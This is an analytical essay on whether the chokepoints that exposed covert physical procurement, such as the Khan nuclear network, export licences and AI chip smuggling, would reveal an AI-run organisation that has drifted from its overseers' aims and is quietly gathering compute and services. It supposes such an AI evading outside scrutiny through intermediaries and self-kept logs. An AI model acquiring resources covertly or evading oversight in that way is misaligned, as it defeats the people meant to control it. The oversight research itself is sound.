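# Whether the chokepoints that expose covert buying of physical goods exist for compute and digital services

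## What made covert buying of physical goods detectable?

Procurement detection means working out what an organisation is really doing from what it buys, who it buys from and how the goods are shipped. Investigators of secret weapons programmes rely on it because few countries can make everything such a programme needs. A government that hides a laboratory still has to order special metals, vacuum pumps and precision machine tools from suppliers and have them shipped.

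The same method might work on a newer kind of hidden purpose. An AI-run organisation is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating decisions, including what to buy. It has drifted if it comes to pursue aims that the people responsible for it did not set and would not approve. Its internal records might reveal the drift, but an outsider, meaning anyone without access to those records, such as a regulator, journalist, researcher or supplier, has to judge it by its actions. If a drifted organisation were gathering resources, could an outsider tell from its purchases?

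Much of what the organisation would buy involves no shipment. It would want compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It could buy and install chips, or rent computers over the internet from a cloud provider, a company that runs them in its own data centers. It could pay for API access, which lets it use a model or other software that stays on the provider's servers. It could also hire people it never meets. Whether these purchases are as detectable as shipped goods depends on what made shipped goods detectable, and customs paperwork contributed less to that than one might expect.

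### The paper trail of one machine

In August 1975 a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium contacted a Dutch company about high-frequency inverters, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). These inverters control the speed of electric motors, and Pakistan wanted them for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. Today, a buyer might order a similar device from an American manufacturer for a destination that requires a licence.

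A covert purchase leaves records from the first inquiry. The buyer tells the seller what frequency and power it needs, how many units it wants, and where to send them, and the seller keeps the emails, quotation, purchase order and invoice. The buyer can lie about its name and purpose, but it has much less room to lie about the specification, because a device built to the wrong one is useless to it. A sales engineer who knows the trade may therefore notice that a supposed textile mill has asked for something no textile mill needs.

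The seller then applies for an export licence. In the United States the application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses and now also pursues AI chip smugglers. The bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The application names the item, the intermediaries and the end user, the party that will finally use it. It often comes with an end-user statement, in which the end user declares what the item is for and promises not to pass it on. This statement is the easiest document in the chain to fake because it is the only one that the buyer's side writes by itself.

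Transport adds records from people who have no stake in the buyer's story. The exporter or its freight forwarder files a customs declaration giving the description, value, quantity and consignee of the goods. The carrier issues a bill of lading, or an air waybill for air freight, which is a receipt for the cargo that names the sender and the recipient. The carrier has commercial reasons to get the container number and destination right, but it generally takes the sender's word for what is inside a sealed container. When the goods arrive, the importer or its broker files a second customs declaration with a different government, and whoever delivers the goods collects a signature.

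After installation there may be an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that the item is where and what the buyer declared. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) sets out how one works. A specialist at the bureau searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions and proposes one for a visit. Staff arrange the visit with the US embassy and the host government. The specialist also asks the exporter for copies of the licence, the export declaration, the bill of lading, the purchase order or invoice, and if possible photographs or technical specifications. An officer goes to the site with these, looks for the machine and reports back, and a supervisor settles the rating:

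- Favourable, if the end user is complying with the licence and the rules.
- Unfavourable, if there are signs of misuse or of diversion, which means sending an item to a user or use other than the declared one.
- Unverified, if the officer could not complete the check. In one case the company ignored the request and turned out to have no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone.

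An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the parties on a watch list, so that their next licence application gets a harder look.

To deceive everyone along this route, a buyer has to tell one consistent story to the seller, the forwarder, the carrier, two customs services and perhaps an inspector. Each keeps its own records, whether to get paid, collect duty or avoid a fine, so a buyer who fools one still has to fool the others. It is easier to break the paper trail at a trading company in a third country. The documents are accurate up to that company, and a new set begins there.

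### The Khan network and the BBC China

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist widely known as the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, built a network in the 1970s to buy centrifuge parts abroad. He and his associates later used it to sell the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya's order was by far the most ambitious. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) puts it at 10,000 centrifuges with roughly a hundred different components each, or about a million parts. The network divided the work among about six key workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

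One covert order left an unusually full public record. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, brought the order to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which ran a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir presented the parts as oil and gas components. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium tube and bar from a metals supplier in Singapore. The grades were uncontrolled, so the purchase did not concern the staff. SCOPE machined 14 types of part and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million Malaysian ringgit.

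SCOPE's delivery notes and packing lists named companies in Dubai, and the police found no document that connected the factory to Libya. The one discrepancy was in a note from August 2002, which gave the address of one Dubai firm although the goods went to another on the instructions of Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant whom Tahir had placed in the factory. An alert auditor might have queried this, but would have been led only to a second Dubai address. Tinner also took back each drawing once the staff had finished the part, and when he left in October 2003 he took the hard disk from his computer. Albright and Hinderstein describe the same pattern outside Malaysia, where workshops sent finished parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates and the network repackaged them there and sent them on.

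Inspecting the parts revealed little about their purpose. When the police showed photographs of them to specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and nuclear research institute, the specialists could not confirm that they were pieces of a centrifuge, because other industries use similar shapes. The police concluded that to recognize the parts, someone would first have to know that a secret network existed. That conclusion deserves some caution because Malaysia had an obvious interest in finding that a local company had acted innocently, but Albright and Hinderstein also thought SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the network.

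On 4 October 2003 the German-owned cargo ship BBC China, bound from Dubai for Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. According to one account relayed in Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux?* (RUSI, 2023), US and Italian authorities gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. They removed five containers, which held about 25,400 aluminium parts of nine types in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them.

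Documents played a part, since container numbers come from shipping paperwork, but the authorities already knew which numbers to ask for. US intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. *Case Study: Libya* (2005), by the US commission that reviewed American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, attributed the detection of the ship to various collection efforts whose details remain classified, and described the penetration of the network as critical to understanding Libya's nuclear work. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* reported that the CIA and Britain's MI6 had arranged the seizure jointly and apparently had a mole in the operation. According to another account, which OODA Loop reposted, the CIA was inside the Malaysian factory and satellites followed the cargo to Dubai, where somebody relabelled it "used machinery". That account relies on what American officials told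 reporters, and the exact mix of spies, satellites and documents is still unclear. None of these accounts credits a licensing officer, a customs clerk or a suspicious supplier with the detection.

Even with that much help, the authorities who searched the BBC China found only the nuclear equipment their intelligence had pointed them to. They missed centrifuge parts made in Turkey, which stayed on board and reached Libya. The United States and its allies learned of the mistake when Libya later handed the parts over. Tahir told the Malaysian police that a consignment of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators also went through Dubai to Libya two weeks after the seizure, and nobody stopped it.

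Twenty-eight years passed between the first inverter inquiry and Taranto, and the network sold nuclear technology for 16 of them, counting from 1987, when Iran received its first centrifuge assistance. Detection was slow, but much of the delay came from a failure to act on existing suspicions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest Khan in the late 1970s and early 1980s, because they wanted to keep watching him. Western agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran's centrifuge programme by the early 1990s, and UN inspectors came across Khan's offer to Iraq in the mid-1990s. Albright and Hinderstein complain that Washington had plenty of hints but put other priorities first.

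The physical goods and their paperwork did little to raise suspicion in this case, but they did a great deal to confirm and extend it once it had arisen from other sources. The logo on the boxes identified the factory, and police used the factory's delivery notes to trace the route as far as Dubai. The seizure gave the American and British governments evidence they could show Libyan officials without exposing all their sources, as Salisbury notes, and Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003. The seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where South African authorities found a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

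### How often anyone looks

One famous intelligence success may give a lopsided picture, since routine catches rarely make the news. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025. Some of those presumably began when a clerk spotted an odd form, but the bureau does not publish how many. It does publish the number of end-use checks, which was 1,840 in 73 countries that year.

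The significance of that number depends on how much trade it covers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compared checks made after shipment with all US exports to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment | Exports for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.57 million | 84 | about 18,600 |
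| 2021 | 2.07 million | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2.02 million | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1.91 million | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1.79 million | 174 | about 10,300 |

In 2024, about 0.01 percent of shipments got a visit. That figure understates how often risky goods are checked, because the first column counts every export, including soybeans. The bureau objected to this kind of comparison when the inspector general used it in the Russia audit, saying that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and many of the rest pose no security risk. The objection is fair, and the share of risky, controlled shipments that get a visit must be higher, but neither side gives the figure. The inspector general replied that the bureau has no systematic way to work out how many checks would be enough, which the objection does not address. The auditors recommended an assessment to find out,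 but the bureau declined, saying a target would push officers to rush.

Of the 642 checks that the bureau selected for China and Hong Kong over the five years, 99 were still open in its case system at the time of the audit. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but nobody had rated them and closed the files, and half had waited for more than a year. In 13 cases the delay kept a party with a bad result off the watch list, and managers learned of these problems from the audit.

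The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found similar problems on the Russian side, along with some evidence that checks work when officers make them. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, and the bureau cites the non-favourable rate of almost 20 percent as a sign of effectiveness. It may be, but most of the non-favourable results were unverified, which can mean that the company is a front or merely that officers found the gate locked. Specialists also pick shipments that already look suspicious, so the rate doesn't measure how much diversion occurs in trade overall.

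Choosing which checks to carry out is also hard. Eight specialists chose them, largely by searching millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official likened to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. In 111 of the 157 checks auditors reviewed, the case system lacked the supporting documents. For seven, the specialists could find no documents at all, including the officer's own trip report. During the period, the bureau had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has separately warned that monitoring may be inconsistent across regions without dedicated staff for these checks.

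A physical shipment nearly always leaves records, but there is little chance that anyone will read them unless the buyer already looks suspicious.

### Seeing and stopping

Investigators call a port or licensing office a chokepoint because most purchases of a certain kind must pass through it, and someone there can see them, stop them, or both. Seeing and stopping are separate powers, a distinction that *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains most clearly. The paper first explains why traffic concentrates in a few hubs as economic networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and many services become more valuable as more people use them. Companies build these hubs for efficiency or market power, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes.

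A government with power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few watchers can observe everyone else. It can also limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their "chokepoint" covers only the second power, so it is narrower than the sense investigators usually give the word. A government may have one power without the other. In their analysis, the United States could oblige the companies at the internet's hubs to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. The United States and its allies had both powers over the messaging system that banks use for international transfers, provided they agreed with one another.

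Physical trade also has some controls that can stop a shipment and others that mainly reveal it. A licence requirement can stop an inverter before it leaves the factory, while a customs declaration mainly lets an agency see it leave. Almost all end-use checks happen too late to stop a shipment. Of the 1,840 that the Bureau of Industry and Security completed in fiscal year 2025, 54 took place before the goods shipped and 1,786 after. An officer who finds an empty office in Hong Kong can make that buyer's next purchase harder, but the goods from this one have already shipped.

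The powers to watch a buyer and to stop it can also conflict, because stopping a buyer reveals that someone was watching. In the 1970s, American officials chose to watch when they talked the Dutch out of arresting Khan, and the network grew. In 2003 they chose to stop a shipment. Albright and Hinderstein report a suspicion that news of the seizure came out too early and gave some members of the network time to destroy evidence. Both choices had drawbacks, and it is not obvious that a better-informed official would have made the first one differently.

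Farrell and Newman's theory has two limits when applied to other purchases. First, it does not cover markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity without shared infrastructure, because no hub forms there. SCOPE's aluminium came close to this case, since it was an ordinary industrial material that the factory could order without a licence. Second, the theory concerns governments. A journalist or researcher looking at the same hub has no power to stop anything and can see only what a government or company chooses to release.

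### Five tests

Whether a kind of purchase can expose its buyer seems to depend on five factors, though none of the sources presents them as a set. These factors indicate how much evidence there is to find, but not whether anyone will have reason to look for it. In the Khan case, spies provided that reason.

1. Few sellers supply it. If five companies in the world make a device, an investigator can ask all five who has been buying. Common aluminium tube fails this test at once, and so does anything else with hundreds of interchangeable suppliers.

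2. Someone other than the buyer makes a record of the purchase. A bill of lading passes and an end-user statement fails. A seller's invoice passes only if the seller is honest, and the Malaysian police believed that some of Khan's suppliers knew what the parts could be for.

3. Something remains that an inspector can examine later. An officer can look for a machine, or for the building that was supposed to house it. In early 2004 inspectors in Libya could still find and remove the centrifuges that Khan's network had delivered. A service leaves nothing of the kind once the buyer has used it.

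4. The quantity tracks what the buyer can do with it. The BBC China's containers held 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings, which looks like parts for about 2,200 machines. This test needs care. The commission's *Case Study: Libya* criticised analysts who had treated buying parts as if it were the same as being able to use them. US agencies had judged that Libya could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a warhead as early as 2007, a date that inspections showed to be unrealistic, and much of what Khan sold barely made it out of the packing crates, as the RUSI commentary puts it. A purchase puts a rough upper limit on capability and may tell an investigator little else.

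5. Outsiders can obtain the records. The shipment counts in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's China audit come from unpublished export data, and at the bureau's request the public version leaves out which kinds of goods went unchecked. SCOPE's delivery notes became public because the Malaysian police chose to release them, three months after the CIA and MI6 had come to ask for help. A record that only a customs agency can read may be enough for a regulator. For a journalist, a researcher or a worried supplier, it might as well not exist.

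## What happened when export controls were extended to software and know-how?

Governments have already tried to control transfers that involve no shipment. A centrifuge part has to be shipped, but its drawing can be emailed, and an engineer who has made one can explain the method in conversation. Officials call it an intangible transfer when controlled software or know-how moves electronically or through a person who knows it. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives examples of the distinction. Taking a CD-ROM of controlled software abroad is an ordinary export, while emailing controlled data abroad or travelling abroad to teach a workshop on a controlled subject is an intangible transfer.

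The officials who police these transfers have a published list of what to look for, legal power to demand records and several decades of practice. An outsider watching an AI-run organisation would have none of these advantages, so if the officials still see little, the outsider should expect to see less.

### How the law covers a transfer without a shipment

Many of the shared rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on common control lists for arms and for dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. In 2001 its members agreed that national laws should allow controls on listed software and technology whatever the means of transfer. In *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006), they described such controls as critical to the credibility of a country's export control system. But under another of their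 understandings, governments are expected to control intangible technology only as far as their own legislation allows.

The EU's dual-use regulation treats sending listed software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU as an export. Winston's *Pocket Guide to EU Export Control and Regulation*, a law firm's handbook, points out that this holds even if nobody pays and ownership does not change, as when one branch of a company sends a file to another. Such a transfer may produce no purchase order, invoice or payment, which are the records procurement detection normally starts from.

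US law goes further and treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if it happens inside an American university laboratory. A similar rule applies abroad, so a European laboratory that holds technology of US origin may have to track the nationalities of its staff and students.

Governments disagree about where a transfer takes place when a file is stored in the cloud. Bromley and Maletta's comparison of national rules found that Germany treated moving controlled data to a server outside the EU as an export. Britain based its rules on where the person opening the file was, so a company could upload it to a foreign server without a licence but needed one before someone abroad could read it. In February 2025, WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* reported a new SIPRI analysis that found states still divided,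 including over software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it.

### What replaced customs

Suppose a Dutch company wants to email the drawings of a controlled pump to a partner in Brazil. It must decide for itself whether the drawings are on the control list, because no customs officer will ask. This can be unclear, since the rules cover only the technology required to reach the controlled level of performance, and they exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. If the company decides that it needs a licence, it applies for either an individual licence, which covers a particular end user, or a broader one that allows repeated transfers.

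The company must keep a record of what it sent and to whom. Bromley and Maletta note that this can mean logging every email, download and upload that contains controlled material. Officials may visit later to compare the logs with the licence, as they do in Britain for companies with broader licences. *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley, 2019) lists what an auditor trained in computer forensics could examine, including help-desk reports, server logs, invoices and payments. An auditor can review many exports together, which is an advantage over a customs officer, who sees one consignment at a time.

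The weakness of these audits is that the company under audit wrote most of the records. Bromley and Maletta report that Dutch customs authorities had voiced concerns about whether they could check effectively, and add that it is unclear how customs would detect a company generating false data. Nobody outside the company writes the equivalent of a bill of lading for an email. A cloud provider handles the file much as a shipping line handles cargo, but according to a Rolls-Royce policy document that Bromley and Maletta quote, most providers refuse responsibility for whether their customers' data complies with export controls. A government could try to intercept the traffic instead, but Bauer and Bromley found that even EU countries differ enormously in their legal powers and technical ability to do so.

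Several governments rely on visa officers to control know-how that people carry in their heads. Britain requires many foreign postgraduates to obtain a certificate before they study subjects that could help a programme to build weapons of mass destruction. Rihab Taha, who studied at the University of East Anglia around 1979 and later led Iraq's biological weapons work, is the kind of case such screening is meant to prevent. But her subject was plant disease, and it is unclear whether Iraq sent her to learn anything for a weapons programme or simply made use of her afterwards, so a visa officer could have asked every sensible question and found nothing. Courts may also limit the screening. Dutch judges ruled that singling out students by nationality was discriminatory unless an international obligation, such as UN sanctions on North Korea, required it.

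The last resort is prosecution after a transfer has happened. Investigators who suspect a transfer can search business documents, internal messages and bank records for proof, but, as in the Khan case, the suspicion has to come from a source other than those records.

### How many cases there have been

Bauer and Bromley found no case, up to December 2019, in which an EU member state had prosecuted a violation of the controls on intangible transfers. They put more weight on the difficulty of detecting violations than on the possibility that violations were rare. To catch someone carrying a controlled file on a flash drive, an officer would have to pick out the right traveller, look at the files and recognise that one of them was controlled. They consider this extremely unlikely without intelligence or a specialist operation. Transfers by email or in conversation are even harder to detect.

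More recent figures are available only for all violations combined. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), member states reported 270 infringements of the dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and penalties rose from 122 to 144. Some of these infringements may have involved emails or downloads rather than physical goods. The same report counts 133,470 authorisations and notifications for dual-use trade in 2024, and 487 denials. Licensing therefore gives governments a lot of information about exporters who come forward, but seldom stops them.

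The United States has prosecuted some violations. In 2009 a court sentenced a retired professor to four years in prison for arms export violations involving a Chinese citizen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, cites the case of Jonathan Yet Wing Soong, who transferred specialised aeronautics software to a Beijing university with links to China's military. Prosecution is evidently possible, but a handful of convictions can't be used to estimate how many transfers went unnoticed.

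This blind spot mattered less to weapons inspectors than one might expect, because files alone are rarely enough to build a weapon. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first bomb, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to explode their own. They lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Bromley and Maletta conclude that a lack of this skill slows a programme but does not stop it, and that stolen data is even less useful if the thief cannot also obtain controlled goods. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, but he also had his own experience and a list of suppliers. His programme still had to buy goods, which gave investigators another chance to detect it.

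### Encryption

The United States used to control strong encryption software much as it controlled weapons. Bromley and Maletta trace the dispute to the 1970s and 1980s, when programmers began to argue that the controls weakened computer security, hurt American companies and violated free speech. The dispute peaked in the 1990s. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case without charges in January 1996, by which time anyone with an internet connection could get the program.

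Large companies behaved differently. Netscape, whose web browser led the market, offered strong encryption at home and a deliberately weaker version abroad. For a time, the controls limited what ordinary foreign customers could buy from American companies, but they did little to stop a determined user. The government was therefore harming its own software industry for a doubtful gain in security, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export most retail encryption products after a technical review.

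Encryption controls survive in a milder form. Information-security products made up 21 percent of the value of the EU's individual and general export authorisations in 2024. Many European governments want to keep the controls partly because so many other products contain encryption, which makes the controls useful for monitoring trade in those products too. For instance, before the Wassenaar Arrangement listed intrusion software in 2013, governments could already require licences for such spyware because it contained encryption.

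A software vendor can move more easily than a factory with specialised machines, however. Germany required individual licences for Gamma International's intrusion software, along with certificates promising that customers would not use it on German devices. Gamma's parent group later moved this work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to reports that Bromley and Maletta cite.

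### Files for 3D printers

A design file for a 3D printer contains much of what a skilled machinist once had to know. Bromley and Maletta warned that 3D printing could let people make more kinds of controlled items from data, which would weaken the protection that the need for tacit knowledge has provided.

The best-known test of these controls began in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for a mostly plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and other sites hosted copies. After years of litigation, the US government kept a licence requirement for putting ready-to-print gun files online. It can enforce the requirement against a publisher who uses a real name, but it has no practical way to find everyone who holds a copy.

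Companies are easier to pursue than people who download free files from mirror sites, who may leave only an internet address in a server log. In 2023 the printer manufacturer 3D Systems settled US allegations that it had sent controlled design data to China, partly by email while it sought manufacturing quotes. When a business asks for quotes, investigators can draw on its correspondents, its invoices and employees who remember the order.

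Governments can in principle intervene before publication. The Dutch authorities made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he published research on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. He received the licence but challenged the need for it, and a court upheld the requirement in 2013. His work was already famous, however, and an author whom no official has heard of can publish without applying. For 3D printing, governments in the control groups have also discussed tighter controls on the printers and their materials, which are physical goods that somebody has to ship.

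### The weights of AI models

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same approach to AI. It added a category to its control list, ECCN 4E091, for model weights, the numbers set during training that a computer needs to run the model. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) sets out the terms. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, including models that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips. Exporters needed a licence for any destination, unless the recipient was based in one of a few allied countries and kept the weights in a secure facility. For most other recipients, the bureau would apply a presumption of denial. It exempted open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one.

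The control had some promising features. Very few companies could train such a model, so the bureau would have had few exporters to watch. The control also enlisted cloud providers. If the US subsidiary of a company based outside the allied countries rented computers to train a controlled model, the provider was supposed to ask whether the subsidiary planned to export the weights.

That question would have produced only the customer's own answer. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI wrote in 2026 that transfers of AI models are almost always intangible and much less visible to the authorities, who have to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics. A missed transfer is also more serious because the need for tacit knowledge protects weights much less than it protects bomb designs. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copied model without years of apprenticeship.

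Nobody learned how well the control would have worked, because two days before companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security deleted the category on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced licences for data centers serving Chinese companies remotely, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

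This control ended for political reasons. Industry and allied governments had protested against the wider rule, which mostly concerned chips, and a new administration disliked it. The control's 22 months on the books therefore provide no evidence about whether detection works. The exemptions would still have weakened the control eventually, because each improvement in the best open-weight model would have exempted more closed models.

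### Software sanctions on Russia

In Russia's case, governments specified which customers vendors had to stop serving. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies. In June 2024 the United States announced that, from September, it would ban providing people in Russia with IT consulting, or with support and cloud services for similar software. Microsoft had already told Russian business customers in March 2024 that it would suspend their access to its cloud products. These customers could not easily switch to another Western vendor, since the European Commission counts 39 members, including Japan and South Korea, in the coalition that maintains broadly similar export controls on Russia.

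The effect on Russian companies is hard to judge. A vendor can switch off a cloud service within hours, but a company that has installed a program on its own machines can often keep using it without updates. It can also turn to Russian products or pirated copies. Losing support probably hurts most when a company depends on frequent changes to complicated software.

A cloud vendor can detect a hidden customer more easily than a company that sells valves can, because its product connects to its own servers whenever somebody uses it. If an account registered in Dubai always logs in from Moscow, the vendor can notice. The customer can respond by routing its traffic through Dubai, or by having a local affiliate buy the subscription and do the work there. Some customers will be careless and get caught, but the vendor holds the evidence, so outsiders would learn of these cases only if the vendor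 chose to report them.

Even a diligent vendor knows to check whether a customer is Russian only because of the sanctions rule. No comparable fact identifies an organisation whose AI systems have drifted. An order for high-frequency inverters could reveal a centrifuge programme because few other buyers needed them, whereas nearly every large business subscribes to accounting software.

### Compliance inside firms

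Defenders of intangible controls can fairly object that the number of people caught is a poor measure of success. Most exporters want to stay within the law, and the controls give them reasons to set up ways of complying. A company must have an internal compliance programme to qualify for an EU global licence, which covers repeated transfers. Such licences accounted for €36.5 billion of trade in 2024, or 47 percent of all the dual-use trade that EU governments authorised. British officials look at a company's record with individual licences before they let it use a broader one, so a careless company can be refused the more convenient licence. Audits also allow honest companies to find and correct their mistakes. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment argued more modestly in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that controls made proliferation harder but could not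 completely block it.

Netscape's weaker browser shows that export controls on software can work when a company limits its own product, so that no inspector has to intercept downloads. A control that leads a few dominant vendors to do this may achieve a good deal without any detection.

It achieves much less against someone who means to evade it. Bauer and Bromley, who support efforts to build a culture of compliance, concede that such efforts have almost no effect on companies or individuals who set out to break the rules. An AI-run organisation that had drifted might be in that group. It might also lack the people compliance depends on: the engineer who recognises a controlled drawing, the manager who refuses to send it and the colleague who calls the authorities. If AI systems did most of that work, an auditor would be relying on logs those same systems had kept.

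The organisation's suppliers would still employ such people, and they would have a reason to protect their own licences. But a supplier's compliance officer works from a list of controlled items. She can check a product's performance against the published thresholds without knowing what the customer intends, and most of what an AI-run organisation needs to buy would not be on the list.

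## Can AI chips be followed like other controlled goods?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and chips, unlike drawings, must be physically shipped. Of everything an AI-run organisation might buy, chips are the most similar to the centrifuge parts that Khan's customers needed.

### The case for watching compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments could oversee AI more easily through its hardware than through its other ingredients. Anyone who has data, an algorithm or a trained model can pass on a copy and keep the original. Compute differs in four ways:

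- It is detectable. Large AI projects often need thousands of specialised chips, in a data center that consumes a lot of power.
- It is excludable, which means that a supplier or a government can keep a particular user from getting it.
- It is quantifiable. US export rules, for example, score chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800.
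- Few firms make it. A small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on.

On paper, AI chips do well on most of the tests that centrifuge parts passed, but two differences make them harder to follow. First, an inverter's specification was a clue to its purpose, whereas a company can use the same AI chip for drug discovery, customer service or almost anything else. Second, the industry is most concentrated at the factory, and a great many server makers, distributors, resellers and cloud companies operate between the factory and the user.

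Sastry and colleagues expected some buyers to evade controls and discussed an international registry of AI chips, among other measures. Chip smuggling to China is the best evidence of how well anyone can track chips without such a registry.

### The scale of smuggling

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is the most detailed public estimate. It measures a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the total in two ways.

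They first collected allegations of chip diversion through the end of 2025 from indictments and news reports. These allegations cover roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips.

The researchers then had to guess what share of diversion is ever discovered. Their median guess is about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. A footnote gives the range as 10 to 60 percent, but the main text and conclusion both use the wider one. They based the guess on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), and used little evidence about chips.

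Epoch AI's median estimate from the diversion evidence is about 530,000. This is below the roughly 1.1 million that would follow if 282,000 were a quarter of the total, because the researchers first discounted the allegations. They assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing at Megaspeed did. They also took off about 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. The midpoints of these ranges leave about 153,000 H100-equivalents, and if that is a quarter of the total, the total is about 610,000. The published median comes from a simulation that draws random values for each unknown, so it does not match this calculation exactly.

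The second estimate is based on sales by dealers inside China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and some talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024. The researchers multiplied a range for the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for what each sold (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year). They then scaled the result up because some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer.

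| Evidence | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of all the compute in China. Its interval is narrower than the other two partly because the researchers averaged random draws from both estimates, which narrows the range without adding evidence. Smugglers moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, but nobody can say whether investigators have noticed most of them or a small fraction.

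An earlier estimate was based on even less evidence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put smuggling in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. It relied on reports from six news outlets and 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is similar, at 169,000 chips, but the two are not fully independent because Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the one from CNAS.

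### Catching a seller and catching a shipment

Epoch AI explains a detection rate of 25 percent, which sounds high for smuggling, by arguing that it is easier to find out about a shipment than to intercept it. A customs officer gets one chance to catch each crate, but a company that diverts servers every month accumulates orders, invoices, payments and messages. Once investigators have grounds to demand the records behind one sale, they can read about all the earlier ones. The chips from those sales then count as detected, even though they may be long gone.

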